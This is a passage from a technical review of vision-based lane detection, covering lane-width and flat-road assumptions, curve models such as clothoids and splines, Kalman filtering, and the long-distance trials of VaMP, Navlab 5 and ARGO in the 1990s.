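*Real time vehicle distance estimation using single view geometry* (2020) calculates the camera's height from a known lane width and the detected horizon. The installer then doesn't have to measure the height, but an error in the lane width affects every distance estimate. If the program assumes a width of 3.6 metres on a 3.0-metre lane, it calculates a camera height of 1.56 metres instead of 1.3 and overestimates the distance to the vehicle in front by 20%.

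### A wider lane or a different slope

All these calculations fail if the lane really does change width, because a single image doesn't show which assumption is false. The lane that looked 4.9 metres wide at 54.7 metres has at least three explanations:

| Explanation | True distance | True width |
|---|---|---|
| Flat road, camera tilted down by 0.5° | 40 m | 3.6 m |
| Level camera, road 0.35 m higher at that point | 40 m | 3.6 m |
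| Level camera, flat road, widening lane | 54.7 m | 4.9 m |

Looking at more of the road doesn't necessarily help. When the car's nose dips by half a degree, a straight 3.6-metre lane appears to widen steadily by 1 metre every 41 metres. An extra lane that opens over 150 metres widens the road at almost the same rate. If the widening is all on one side, as at an exit, it looks like the same pitch combined with a small change of heading. A program that assumes a fixed width will then shift its estimate of the horizon to account for the exit, while one that assumes a flat road may report an exit at the foot of a hill.

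DeMenthon's *Inverse Perspective of a Road from a Single Image* (1986) assumes a constant width and no bank (sideways slope), but lets the road rise and fall. The method describes the road as a series of horizontal lines across it, all equally long and at right angles to its centre line. Starting with a flat patch near the car, the program picks a point on one edge of the road in the image and looks for the matching point on the other edge. If several positions fit, it takes the one that changes the slope least.

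DeMenthon tested this on computer-generated images of an S-shaped road, once on level ground, twice over hills and twice through valleys. The flat-road calculation was better on level ground, but the constant-width method came much closer to the true road on the hills and in the valleys. A third method, which looked for parallel edge segments, did badly after the first turn, where its errors accumulated. DeMenthon compared the results by eye, and the road had a constant width and no bank in every test. The tests therefore show how much accuracy is lost by assuming a flat road on hills, but not how well the constant-width method would do on a road that widened.

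The Munich group met the same ambiguity on a real motorway, where lane width should be about as regular as on any road. Dyna-Vision's *Perception of horizontal and vertical curvature* describes the group's estimate of a slight dip where the A8 Autobahn passes under a bridge. The estimated shape was generally right, but its accuracy is unknown because small variations in lane width affect how well the images reveal vertical curvature.

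### Steering from one visible line

The assumed width matters most when the program detects only one of the lane's two lines. It then places the lane's centre half the assumed width away from that line, so the error is half the difference between the true and assumed widths.

Suppose the program assumes a lane width of 3.6 metres and, when it can see only the left-hand line, aims 1.8 metres to the right of it. If the lane is really 5.0 metres wide, its centre is 2.5 metres from the line, so the estimate is off by 0.7 metres. A car 1.9 metres wide still has 0.85 metres between its side and the visible line, so the error isn't necessarily dangerous at first. But when the right-hand line comes back into view, the estimated centre jumps by 0.7 metres, and a controller that reacts quickly will swerve.

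A lane narrower than expected is worse, although the error is smaller. In a lane 2.8 metres wide, the true centre is 1.4 metres from the left-hand line and the estimate is wrong by 0.4 metres. The right side of the car is then 2.75 metres from that line and 0.05 metres from the hidden right-hand line. The failure is silent because the system would still report that the car was centred.

Assuming a known lane width causes little error on many American roads. *Lane Width*, from NACTO, an association of city transport officials, gives 11 to 13 feet (about 3.4 to 4.0 metres) as the range that road designers historically favoured. Within that range, if only one line is visible, assuming a width of 3.6 metres misplaces the lane centre by less than 0.2 metres. The error can be larger in lanes outside the range, and a hidden line doesn't indicate that the lane is within it.

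*Steering assistant* (2018), a patent, describes a system that helps prevent a car from leaving its lane. The system assumes a lane width based on which lines its camera detected earlier. If both lines were visible and one disappears, the system draws a virtual line on the missing side and keeps the last measured width for a preset time. If the visible line changes from left to right, it keeps the previous width. If no lines were visible and one appears, it uses a cautious default, such as 2.8 metres.

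The default avoids the 0.05-metre case above, but in a 3.6-metre lane it puts the missing line 0.8 metres too close. The design steers later and more gently in lanes it treats as narrow, to avoid annoying the driver with needless corrections, so a driver on a wide road with one line gets less help than the road would allow. Holding the last width seems better than using the default across a short gap in motorway paint, but worse at an exit, where the line disappears because the lane is changing.

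Some production systems don't infer a missing line from an assumed lane width. Mazda's *System Operation*, from a 2017 manual, describes a lane-keeping indicator that is white when the camera detects one line and turns green when it detects both. The system goes on standby if the lane is too narrow or too wide. Tests of cars on the market give a better idea of such limits.

### Exits, road works, crests and banked bends

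The width assumption fails most often where drivers have to make decisions. At an exit, the right-hand line may curve away while the left-hand line continues. A program that follows the right-hand line at a fixed distance will steer the car off the motorway. GOLD could have had the same problem even with both lines in view, since it gave more weight to the line with the better score, and an unbroken exit line may well score higher than the broken line opposite. The patent *Vehicle lane keeping techniques* addresses this kind of case. When one line breaks and a different line appears, the controller checks whether the new one is valid. If it isn't, the controller replaces it with a virtual line based on earlier images.

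Road works can break both assumptions at once. Temporary lanes are often narrow, old and new lines may be visible together, and the surface is often uneven. *B-spline-based road model for 3d lane recognition* (2010) reports that construction zones often violate the assumption that the road is a plane, and that rural roads rarely satisfy it. The *Lane-keep Assist System (LAS)* section of a 2023 Mazda manual warns that the system may not operate normally in temporary lanes, in very narrow lanes, or after a bump shakes the car, which changes its pitch.

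At a crest, the road drops below the assumed plane, so points beyond the crest appear closer than they are and the lane seems to narrow, as in the example of the 2% drop. A sharp crest may hide the lines beyond it completely, and no assumption about the surface can make them visible.

On a banked bend, the outer edge of the lane is higher than the inner edge. DeMenthon gives the usual bank as 3% and the maximum as 10%. At 10%, the edges are about 0.18 metres above and below the lane's centre. If the car is still on level road, a program that assumes the road ahead is flat will place two opposite edge points 40 metres away at 46 and 35 metres. At 3%, it will place them at about 42 and 38 metres. Knowing the lane width doesn't correct the error, because the program can no longer match opposite points on the two lines.

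### Measuring width and pitch instead of assuming them

The simplest way to avoid needing a known lane width is to have the program estimate it, while still assuming that it is constant. McCall and Trivedi do this with a Kalman filter, which predicts each quantity from its previous value and then corrects the prediction according to how reliable the new measurement is. They add lane width to the three quantities that describe the car's sideways position and movement. This adds one parameter and a negligible amount of arithmetic, and requires no new sensor.

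The estimate takes time to catch up when the lane width changes. Suppose it moves a tenth of the way towards each new measurement, the camera takes 25 images a second, and the car travels at 108 km/h past an extra lane that opens over 150 metres. The estimated width then lags about 0.26 metres behind the real one. If one line disappears at that moment, the estimated centre is off by 0.13 metres, much less than the 0.7-metre error from assuming a fixed width in a 5-metre lane.

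A program can also let width vary with distance ahead. ASAM's *Lane geometry*, part of a standard for describing roads, gives the width of each stretch as a cubic equation with four coefficients, while a constant width needs only one. Huang and Teller (2010) use a lane model whose width varies along its length, and still let one boundary improve the estimate of the other when paint is faded or hidden. Danescu and Nedevschi (2009), in *Probabilistic Lane Tracking in Difficult Road Scenarios Using Stereovision*, added a parameter for changing width. They tested it successfully on highways but found the simpler model more reliable in cities. They point out that traffic and the camera's focal length limit how much of the lane is visible in cities, which leaves little evidence for estimating the extra parameter.

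For pitch, Collado and colleagues use the point where the two lane lines meet in the image. This point should lie on the horizon, so its height gives the pitch angle φ:

φ = arctan((y_horizon − y_centre)/f)

Here the y values are the heights of the horizon and the image centre in pixels, and f is the focal length. The program makes an overhead view, finds the lines, calculates the pitch, then makes a corrected view and processes the image again. The complete program, which also identifies the type of line, takes about 100 milliseconds on a Pentium IV. A proposed way to save time is to apply each correction to the next image, though the car may have tilted again by then. The method needs no extra sensor, but it requires parallel lines, so a widening lane produces a false pitch.

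Tracking the lane over time helps distinguish pitch from a real change in lane width. A bump rocks the car briefly, whereas a wide stretch of lane stays in the same place as the car approaches. Pitch also has little effect close to the car. Half a degree changes the measured width at 5 metres by only about 3%, so a system can check its earlier estimate when it reaches that stretch. At 108 km/h, the check comes nearly two seconds after the car was 55 metres away, which is late for steering but still useful for correcting the model.

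### Stereo cameras and curved road surfaces

With a second camera, a program can measure depth directly by finding the same feature in both images and calculating its distance from the difference in position. *Extension of IPM to Stereo Vision*, from the ARGO project, explains that matching the features is hard and that assuming a flat road makes it easier. To find obstacles on ARGO, Bertozzi and colleagues made an overhead view from each camera and subtracted one from the other. On a flat, empty road the two views should match, so large differences indicate something that rises above the plane. This method requires a second camera and a second mapping, but avoids a full reconstruction of the scene.

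Danescu and Nedevschi use stereo vision instead of assumptions about the lane itself. Their model has seven parameters: width, horizontal and vertical curvature, sideways offset, pitch, roll and yaw. To find the pitch, the program projects the measured points onto a side view, where the first 10 to 20 metres of road should form a straight line through the origin. It tests 41 angles for each image, from −2 to 2 degrees in steps of 0.1, and favours a line with many points close to it and most of the scene above it.

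They don't carry the pitch over from earlier images, because bumps are hard to predict. If the program picks the nearest step correctly, the remaining error is at most 0.05 degrees, or about a metre at a distance of 40 metres. This is much smaller than errors of 8 to 15 metres, but it requires a second calibrated camera and matching between the two images. Huh, Park and colleagues also reconstructed the road with stereo, and they note in *Vision-based Lane Detection for Passenger Cars* that a passenger car forces a trade-off between computation and processor cost.

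Vertical curvature can describe a smooth rise or fall, but not the several dips that may be in view on a rural road. The 2010 B-spline model represents the height of each side of the road with a B-spline, a flexible curve made of short pieces that join smoothly. Because the left and right sides have separate heights, the model also captures bank. It keeps the clothoid for the road's horizontal course, estimates heights from stereo images and updates all the parameters with a Kalman filter. The two height curves add parameters, and the cameras must measure enough of the road surface to determine them.

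Other three-dimensional models use one camera and depend on width instead. *Reconstruction of 3-D road geometry from images for autonomous land vehicles* (Kanatani and Watanabe, 1990), like DeMenthon's work, describes the road as the path of a horizontal segment of fixed length. DeMenthon's version solves a cubic equation for each new segment, usually for two to four candidate pieces of the opposite edge. *Reconstruct From Top View* (2022) describes a later method that fits a B-spline in three dimensions and uses a known, constant width to determine depth. These models need fewer cameras, but they bring back the confusion between a widening road and a sloping one.

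Bertozzi, Broggi and Fascioli (1998) extended the overhead view to bumps and hills in *An extension to the Inverse Perspective Mapping to handle non-flat roads*, but reported results only on synthetic images. According to *Monocular Ground Normal Prediction for the Road Ahead* (Markó, Rózsa and colleagues, 2026), most methods for estimating the road's tilt still assume a locally flat and straight road.

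Their fix adds an inertial sensor, which measures the car's rotation and acceleration, to a single camera. A neural network matches points on the road between two successive images. If the points lie in one plane, a single 3 × 3 matrix describes how they move, and the program can extract the plane's tilt from it. The inertial sensor supplies the camera's orientation, and a filter smooths the result over time. They report better accuracy and stability than earlier methods on roads of varying slope. But the program still fits a plane to the road, and its region of interest is about 6 metres, which a car at 108 km/h covers in a fifth of a second. It may therefore correct the overhead view near the car but give little warning of a crest.

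Learned systems can estimate the height of lane lines directly, but the old assumptions still enter through training. *Depth3DLane* (2025) explains that some networks infer height from the distortion that a false flat-road assumption creates in the overhead view. In *WS-3D-Lane*, Ai, Ding and colleagues (2022) lacked accurate three-dimensional examples, so they trained their network on two-dimensional image labels by assuming that lane width was constant and that neighbouring lanes were equally high. Such a network needs no width setting when it drives, but an engineer still needs to know which lane widths and slopes were assumed in training to predict where it will fail.

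## Choosing a mathematical model of the road's curve

Once a program has placed the detected markings on the ground, it has a set of points with gaps and errors. It usually turns them into a lane by assuming a type of curve in advance and finding the version that fits best. A simple curve needs few points and is little affected by most errors, but it may not be able to match the road's shape.

### Straight lines, parabolas and clothoids

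A straight-line model has two unknowns, the car's offset and its heading. On a bend of radius R, the lane's centre departs from its tangent at the car by about x²/2R at a distance x ahead. If R is 200 metres, a program that assumes the road continues straight from the car is wrong by 0.25 metres at 10 metres ahead and by 2.25 metres at 30. Lützeler and Dickmanns, in *EMS-Vision*, find a straight line commonly sufficient up to 15 metres. On the same bend, extending the road straight from the car would give an error of 0.56 metres at that distance, but a line fitted to all 15 metres of marking would be off by less than 0.1 metres.

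A parabola adds curvature, which is 1/R for a bend of radius R. McCall and Trivedi's formula for the lane's centre is a parabola. It is nearly exact on gentle bends, with an error of about a centimetre at 30 metres ahead on a circle of 200-metre radius. On a ramp with a 50-metre radius, the lane is 10 metres to the side at that distance, but the parabola puts it at 9 metres.

Well-designed bends rarely start at full curvature, because drivers would have to turn the wheel instantly. Road designers put a clothoid between the straight and the bend. Lützeler and Dickmanns point out that a car follows the same curve when its driver turns the wheel at a steady rate at constant speed. The curvature is:

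c(s) = c₀ + c₁s

Here s is the distance along the road from the car, c₀ is the curvature at the car, and c₁ is the change in curvature per metre. No simple formula gives the exact position of a point on a clothoid, so programs use an approximation for small angles, which appears in Gackstatter, Heinemann and colleagues, in *Fusion of Clothoid Segments for a More Accurate and Updated Prediction*:

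y(x) = y₀ + θx + c₀x²/2 + c₁x³/6

Here y is the curve's sideways position at a distance x ahead of the car, y₀ is its sideways position beside the car, and θ is the angle in radians between the road and the car. Gackstatter and colleagues consider the model accurate enough until the road has turned by 15 degrees. That happens after 52 metres on a bend with a 200-metre radius, but after only 13 metres on a ramp with a 50-metre radius.

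If a road tightens from straight to a radius of 250 metres over 60 metres, its curvature rises from 0 to 0.004 per metre, so c₁ is 0.004/60, or about 0.000067 per square metre. For a car at the start of the bend, the last term shifts the lane 0.71 metres to the side at 40 metres ahead. A program that measures the curvature at the car and leaves out c₁ predicts a straight road, so its estimate at that distance is off by 0.71 metres.

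The loss is much smaller if the camera covers the whole stretch. A parabola fitted to all 40 metres stays within 0.04 metres of the road. One fitted to only the first 20 metres and extended to 40 is off by 0.28 metres. But even the 40-metre fit gives a misleading curvature at the car, a bend of 750-metre radius where the road is still straight. So c₁ matters most for predicting road that the camera can't see and for any function that uses the curvature itself, such as choosing a safe speed.

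The extra term also makes the estimate ambiguous. Gackstatter and colleagues plot one clothoid that starts with a radius of 1,000 metres and another that starts with a radius of 250 metres but tightens more slowly. Over 50 metres, the two stay within about half a metre of each other. Image noise can therefore shift the estimate between very different values of c₀ and c₁ while the curve hardly moves. A program that combines c₀ from one estimate with c₁ from the other would misplace the far end of the curve by more than 3 metres.

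Abramov, Bayer and colleagues (2017), in *A Flexible Modeling Approach for Robust Multi-Lane Road Estimation*, add splines to these three. The four models compare roughly like this:

| Model | Unknowns | Where it fits | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | Straight roads; the first few metres of a bend | Farther ahead on any bend |
| Parabola | 3 | Gentle bends of constant radius | Predicting the start or end of a bend; tight ramps |
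| Clothoid | 4 | Motorway bends and the transitions into them | Road works, junctions, slip roads, some rural roads |
| Cubic spline with m pieces | m + 3 | Double bends and sharp turns | Noisy or sparse measurements |

### Predict, compare and correct

The Munich group kept a running estimate of the road's shape instead of fitting a new clothoid to every image. In *Recursive 3-D road and relative ego-state recognition*, Dickmanns and Mysliwetz (1992) estimated nine numbers that covered the road's horizontal and vertical curvature and the vehicle's state. They updated the estimate 25 times a second, using four Intel 80286 processors and one 386, chips from 1980s personal computers. They tested the system on a hilly country road in VaMoRs, a 5-ton van. The group's VaMP car, which later drove from Munich to Denmark, estimated a similar set: lateral offset, heading, sideways slip, pitch, and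 a clothoid in each of the horizontal and vertical directions.

At the start of each cycle, the program uses the van's speed and steering to predict where the van will be 40 milliseconds later. At 72 km/h the van moves 0.8 metres in that time. The curvature at the van becomes c₀ + 0.8c₁, and if the van points 1 degree away from the lane's direction, its offset changes by 1.4 centimetres. The program uses these values to calculate where each piece of marking should appear in the next image.

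The program then compares the prediction with the image, looking only near where it expects the edges. According to Dickmanns's *Vehicles Capable of Dynamic Vision*, it also uses the prediction to work out which way each painted edge should run, so it can try fewer edge filters. The length of the search depends on how uncertain the measurement is. The result is a list of differences, in pixels, between the edges' predicted and actual positions.

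The last step corrects the nine numbers with an extended Kalman filter, a version of the Kalman filter for equations that are not linear:

new estimate = prediction + K(z − h)

Here z is the measured position of an edge, h is its predicted position, and K sets how much each of the nine numbers changes for every pixel of difference between z and h. The program calculates K from how much the edge would shift in the image if each number changed slightly, and from how uncertain each number and the measurement are. One edge can therefore correct the heading, the curvature and the pitch together.

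For example, suppose the program predicts an offset of 0.30 metres with a standard deviation of 0.10, and measures 0.50 metres from the image with a standard deviation of 0.20. The variances are 0.01 and 0.04, so the program gives the measurement a weight of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04), or one fifth, and moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards it, to 0.34 metres.

This is why the model still works despite shadows and gaps. A tree's shadow across the road makes a strong edge, but it usually runs in the wrong direction or lies outside the area searched. If a truck hides the paint, the program has nothing to compare with its prediction, so it keeps using the prediction.

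The prediction soon becomes inaccurate without new measurements. If the markings disappear just as the van reaches the tightening bend described above, and the program assumes a straight road, the predicted lane is off by 0.09 metres after one second at 72 km/h and by 0.71 metres after two. A good estimator's uncertainty at least grows in the meantime. When Lützeler and Dickmanns drove VaMoRs up to a T-junction, the variance of the estimated distance to the crossroad grew with the cube of time once the estimate relied on prediction alone. A shadow alongside the paint is more dangerous than a gap because it can have the expected position and direction. The program then treats it as a measurement, lowers its uncertainty estimate, and uses the shadow to decide where to search next.

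### Did road models need a powerful computer?

Before 2000, a van had already tracked nine parameters on five small processors, which is hard to reconcile with Bertozzi and colleagues' statement that year that road-shape models need a lot of computing power. Dickmanns estimates that using the predictions to guide the image search made that search 10 to 100 times more efficient.

A rough count makes that plausible. Each of the group's images had about 80,000 pixels, so a program that searches 20 strips of 40 pixels reads 800 pixels, or 1% of the image. Correcting nine numbers from one edge takes around 200 multiplications, so 20 edges take about 4,000 per image, far fewer than the 131,000 subtractions in GOLD's pattern test. The count leaves out the edge filters and the calculation of the predicted positions, but the clothoid itself doesn't seem to account for most of the computation.

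*Road recognition and vehicle guidance*, the group's own account, attributes its early speed partly to this compact description of the road. Curvature describes the road's shape without fixing its position or direction on a map, which leaves fewer numbers to estimate. In 1987 VaMoRs reached 96 km/h on an empty stretch of Autobahn, while competing systems were at least ten times slower. Those systems also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the clothoid, but it does show that a vehicle could use a detailed road model and still drive fast.

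The review's warning applies better to programs that find the road by voting, as SCARF did. Karl Kluge notes in a chapter of Carnegie Mellon's *Annual Report 1991* (1991) that voting is very robust to noise but becomes difficult with more than two or three parameters. With 50 possible values for each, three parameters give 125,000 combinations, four give 6.25 million, and nine give about 2,000 trillion. The Munich program avoided this search because it started each cycle close to the right answer.

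The program still had to find the road at the start and whenever it lost track. Kluge and Thorpe (1989), in *Explicit Models for Road Following*, similarly expected simple operations to handle most of the processing, with computationally heavy recovery procedures running only occasionally. On that reasoning, a detailed model saves computation on a motorway, where the program rarely loses the lane. It may save little on a road where the paint keeps disappearing or the layout keeps changing.

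### When a few bad points bend the curve

Prediction keeps many false edges out of the search, but not all. Carnegie Mellon's YARF fitted its curve to whatever its trackers returned, and Kluge's chapter describes in detail what could go wrong.

YARF modelled the road as lines at fixed distances from a central circular arc, called the spine. Both white lines and the double yellow line therefore helped to determine the same three unknowns: position, heading and curvature. To keep the equations linear, and so quick to solve, YARF replaced the arc with a parabola and moved each point onto the spine along a fixed sideways axis, even where the road had turned.

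Kluge measured the error from these two shortcuts in simulation, with perfect images and the vehicle centred in its lane. They caused very little error 5 to 15 metres from the rear axle, but larger errors farther away. Rotating the points before fitting, so that the sideways axis crossed the road at right angles at their average distance, reduced the error. The error in the lane's centre then stayed below 0.8 metres out to 40 metres, even on bends with a radius of 30 metres.

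False points were a bigger problem. Ordinary least squares picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared distances to the points, so a point far from the road can shift the curve a lot. Suppose YARF detects ten points for the left-hand line, but three are actually on grass 2 metres farther left. If only the line's position is unknown, least squares averages the points and puts the line 0.6 metres too far left. Kluge and Thorpe (1992), in *Representation and Recovery of Road Geometry in YARF*, warn that such errors can make the vehicle drift off the road.

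The false points also tended to lie near the predicted position of the road, because YARF looked for paint there. When the prediction was wrong, these points seemed to confirm it.

Least median of squares is much less sensitive to outliers. It picks the curve with the smallest median squared distance to the points, so the curve only has to fit about half of them well. In the example, a line through the seven correct points has a median of zero, however far away the three points on the grass are. The program repeatedly fits a curve to a small random subset of the points and calculates the median squared distance over all the points. It keeps the curve with the smallest median, and can then discard points far from that curve and refit the rest by ordinary least squares.

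The method can tolerate up to about half the points being wrong, and it needs few attempts. If 30% of the points are wrong and each attempt uses a subset of three points, eleven attempts give a 99% chance that at least one subset is entirely correct.

On a real road that curved right, some of YARF's trackers followed false features on the grass to the left. Least squares gave the wrong shape, but least median of squares recovered the bend. *The YARF System for Vision-Based Road Following* (Kluge and Thorpe, 1995) also reports experimental results that favour least median of squares when the data contain such outliers.

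The median did not help at a motorway exit. A person drove Carnegie Mellon's Navlab II past the exit at 45 mph while YARF tracked the lane. The right-hand line began to curve towards the ramp, and the fitted road curved slightly with it. YARF therefore searched in the wrong places in the next image and lost the left-hand line. By the third image, it was tracking the exit lane while the vehicle went straight on, and it placed the lane's left edge where the vehicle was. Kluge explains that there were too few points for the median to expose the error. More points might not be enough in every such case, because the misleading points came from real paint, and most of the visible paint could belong to the ramp.

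### Strong and weak models

Drawing on their work on road followers, Kluge and Thorpe argue in *Explicit Models for Robot Road Following* (1990) that robots need "strong explicit models" to perceive their surroundings reliably. The program should use a description of the kind of road it is on, where the lines are and what they look like to decide what to search for. In *YARF* (1993), Kluge concludes that richer models make processing simpler and more reliable.

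The best argument for limiting the road's overall shape comes from two vehicle programs of the 1980s that didn't limit it. VITS and FMC's road follower required only flat ground and edges that were parallel at each point, so the road could bend in any way. Kluge's chapter warns that, without a limit on the overall shape, mistakes in detecting the edges could produce serious errors in the estimated road shape. Modeling the road as a circular arc prevents one such error, because an arc can't bend suddenly to follow a false edge.

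But Kluge's own tests suggest that curvature mattered less for steering than this implies. YARF steered much the same with a straight-line model as with an arc. The straight line's main drawback was that it predicted the markings' positions badly on curved roads. A richer model may therefore help mostly by making the markings easier to find, at least if the vehicle moves only a short distance between fits.

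City streets are harder for strong models. Two roads may cross at any angle, with different numbers of lanes, and no single smooth curve describes them. In *A marking-based, flexible approach to intersection detection*, Duchow rejects clothoids because they would limit a program to certain types of intersection. Duchow's program starts with individual painted dashes, projects their outlines onto the ground, and links three or more dashes of similar length into a straight line. It then pairs parallel lines 1.8 to 4.4 metres apart into lanes, whatever their direction or number.

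This program found crossing lanes and pedestrian crossings that a model of the car's own lane would miss, and it processed 12 images a second on a 1.6 GHz laptop processor. Duchow shows example images but gives no error rate. The weaker model assumes regular, broken, straight lines instead of a smooth road, so the program misses lines that curve significantly and solid lines, which don't consist of three dashes. It also fails on roads without paint.

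Lützeler and Dickmanns kept the clothoid and added a model of the junction. They model each road as a band around a clothoid. The band's width can change steadily, and the band ends at the intersection. Near a junction, the program shortens its view of the current road so that it doesn't extend the curve into the crossing. It describes the junction by the widths of the two roads, the angle between them and the radius of the inner corner. VaMoRs used this model to make autonomous turns on unmarked campus roads. The approach depends on the designer having foreseen the type of junction, a dependence Duchow wanted to avoid.

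Neither side was consistently right, and the best choice seems to depend on the stage of the task. A strong model helps a program reject false edges once it is following a road of a known type, but before then it can fit the wrong shape to an unfamiliar road. Kluge's thesis uses both kinds of model. YARF tracked the road with a detailed model, and a separate algorithm used a weak one to find the positions and types of the lines on a new road.

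### What flexibility costs

A spline may fit the road better than a single clothoid because its pieces can bend independently. Abramov and colleagues at the car-parts maker Continental chose a spline because a single clothoid often can't represent construction zones or slip roads. For example, a lane might run straight for 20 metres, shift 3.5 metres sideways over the next 40 metres to pass road works, then run straight for another 20. A single clothoid fitted to all 80 metres misplaces the lane by about 0.4 metres right beside the car, where the road is straight. A spline with joints at both ends of the shift follows the lane more closely.

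That freedom also lets the curve follow noise. Suppose a detector returns one point per metre, each with a random error of 0.2 metres. A parabola fitted to 40 metres of line gives the curvature with a standard error of about 0.0005 per metre, the curvature of a bend with a 1,900-metre radius. A parabola fitted separately to a 10-metre piece has an error 32 times larger, equivalent to a radius of about 60 metres, so a straight road could look like a tight ramp. The pieces of a spline share information through their joints, so the real error is smaller, but it still grows as the pieces get shorter. Zhao and Farrell, in *Optimization-based Road Curve Fitting*, warn that the curvature of a spline fitted by least squares may not reflect that of the road, even when the fit uses recorded road positions.

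Abramov and colleagues constrain their spline by requiring position, heading and curvature to match where two pieces join, and by biasing each new estimate towards the previous one. Their program also ignores any point more than 2 metres from the nearest line. It uses the type of marking to decide which lines should be parallel, then forces them to be parallel. It assumes a narrow dashed line is parallel to its neighbours on both sides, but allows lanes to diverge beyond a solid line or the wide dashes that mark an exit in some countries.

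In their simulations and test-car trials, the program estimated lanes precisely up to 120 metres ahead. But it regained much of its stability by assuming parallel lines again, and it now also relies on the camera to classify those lines correctly. If the camera mistook worn exit markings for an ordinary dashed line, the program could wrongly model the exit as parallel to the motorway.

Another option is to join several clothoids, which allows more shapes than one clothoid while keeping the curvature smooth within each piece. Elster and Henrysson (2026), in *Nonlinear Bayesian Filtering for Road Geometry Estimation Using Multi-Source Observations*, use such a chain for roads that are snow-covered or have worn or hidden markings. They still track the curve with a form of Kalman filter, but combine the camera's view of the paint with map data and the paths of other vehicles.

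## Judging the early systems by three long road trials

The calculations so far show how large an error a false assumption causes, but not how often assumptions are false on real roads. In the 1990s, three research groups gathered evidence on this by letting a computer steer for well over a thousand kilometres, mostly on motorways, with a person ready to take over. Each group published the percentage of the trip driven automatically. The reasons for the takeovers are more useful for choosing assumptions, because they show where the road or the equipment was inadequate.

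### Munich to Odense, 1995

In November 1995 the Munich group's VaMP, a Mercedes saloon, drove to Odense in Denmark, controlling its own steering and speed. It used black-and-white cameras and the group's clothoid estimator. New processors, each ten times as powerful as the old ones, had let the group double the processing rate to 25 images a second with a fifth as many of them.

The car usually travelled at 80 to 130 km/h and reached 180 km/h on a quiet stretch in northern Germany, according to the group's summary, *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*. It very rarely strayed more than 0.2 metres from the middle of its lane. The longest uninterrupted stretch was about 160 km, and four others exceeded 100 km.

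This version of VaMP had no view of the traffic behind it, so the safety driver still had to decide when to change lanes. The car then carried out the manoeuvre, more than 400 times in all. At top speed, the driver also had to look out for distant obstacles.

Dickmanns (2002), in *The development of machine vision for road vehicles in the last decade*, reports that about 95% of the distance needed no intervention. The total distance is less clear, because Dickmanns gives more than 1,600 km for the journey to Odense, while Behringer and Maurer (1996), in *Results on visual road recognition for road vehicle guidance*, give more than 1,600 km of automatic driving to Odense and back. Either way, the driver was in control for about 80 km.

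The group recorded why the driver intervened. At road works, temporary yellow lines ran over the old white ones, and a black-and-white image didn't show which to follow. Low sun shone into the lens, long tunnels were too dark, and bright sunshine with deep shadows had more contrast than the cameras could capture. In some places the lines were missing or very poor.

VaMP also had trouble when another car cut in just ahead. It estimated distance using the point where a vehicle touches the road, and its own bonnet hid that point within about 6 metres.

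### Pittsburgh to San Diego, 1995

Carnegie Mellon's Navlab 5, a 1990 Pontiac minivan, had crossed the United States that July. Crowe and Jochem (2015), in *Back to the Future*, put the cost of its hardware and software at under $20,000; Jochem was one of the two researchers who made the trip. The van had one colour camera, a gyroscope, a GPS receiver and a computer equivalent to a 486DX2, an ordinary PC of the time. It used GPS only to measure speed, because cheap GPS was too inaccurate for positioning and there were no suitable maps.

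RALPH steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles (4,501 of 4,585 km), or 98.2%. The researchers worked the throttle and brake, according to the Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*, so RALPH never had to control the distance to other traffic.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) lists low sun, shadows and newly paved roads without markings as reasons for the takeovers. RALPH didn't need paint and could even use the position of the car ahead, but fresh asphalt also lacks wheel tracks and oil stains, so several of RALPH's alternatives to paint were missing too.

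### Around Italy, 1998

The University of Parma's ARGO car toured Italy from 1 to 6 June 1998. Its GOLD vision software found the lane, a motor on the steering column turned the wheel, and a person controlled the speed.

The ARGO Project gives a distance of about 2,000 km, 94% of it automatic, but that percentage looks too high. *The ARGO Autonomous Vehicle's Vision and Control Systems* (Broggi, Bertozzi and colleagues, 1999) reports results for each of the seven stages, which total 1,860 km and average 91% automatic when weighted by distance. The project's total of 1,950 automatic kilometres doesn't fit either, since it would be more than 97% of the trip. The team had to switch the system off at toll stations and in queues, and leaving those out might explain the higher figures. The stage results seem safer to use because they are more detailed.

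ARGO encountered many tunnels, road works, diversions, and stretches with worn or missing lines. Where the road wasn't flat, ARGO's flat-road assumption made the car shift sideways in its lane. Broggi and colleagues report that this never caused a serious problem, because motorway lanes were wide enough.

Up to 90 or 95 km/h, ARGO's steering was not noticeably different from a human driver's. At higher speeds ARGO tended to weave within its lane, possibly because of the steering control rather than lane detection. The controller aimed at a point 1.5 seconds ahead, but never more than 33 metres away, so at ARGO's top speed of 123 km/h the point was only one second ahead.

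### Was it the road or the camera?

One way to separate the causes is to ask whether the system would still have lost the lane with a perfect camera in the same place. If so, an assumption about the road was false; otherwise, the problem was the image.

| Cause | Trial | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of lines at road works | VaMP | Assumption that the paint marks only one lane |
| Worn or missing lines | VaMP, ARGO | Assumption that the road has clear paint |
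| New asphalt without markings | Navlab 5 | Assumption that some visible feature runs along the lane |
| Uneven or sloping road | ARGO | Flat-road assumption (sideways shift, but no serious problem) |
| Low sun | VaMP, Navlab 5 | Camera |
| Tunnels | VaMP, ARGO | Camera |
| Deep shadows | VaMP, Navlab 5 | Camera, and possibly false edges |
| Vehicle hiding the lines | ARGO | View of the road |
| Vehicle cutting in | VaMP | Distance estimate |

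The failure at road works is the hardest to classify. Dickmanns attributes it to the lack of colour, and a colour camera would have distinguished the yellow lines from the white. But the program would also have needed the rule that yellow lines replace white ones. That rule doesn't hold everywhere, since American roads use yellow for the permanent line between opposing traffic. It seems better to attribute the failure to a false assumption about the road, which a colour camera can help correct.

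The camera failures all came from the cameras' limited brightness range. Bertozzi and colleagues explain that a conventional camera could handle a brightness ratio of 500 to 1 within one image, while most driving applications needed 10,000 to 1. This limit is why ARGO's images saturated at tunnel exits, and repainting the lines there would not have helped.

The accounts of the three trials provide little evidence about rain. Neither Dickmanns's list nor Carnegie Mellon's includes it. Broggi and colleagues mention varied weather on the ARGO tour, but they don't break down the takeovers by weather.

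### One hour of ARGO's log

The ARGO Project's *Detailed analysis of an hour of automatic driving* covers 7 to 8 pm on 2 June 1998, on a three-lane motorway roughly between Vicenza and Ferrara. Automatic control ended in four situations. The system returned control by itself and warned the driver at a pair of tunnels, and again at the end of an overtaking manoeuvre, when something hid the markings. A person switched the system off in the other two situations, at places without lane markings, one of them at road works.

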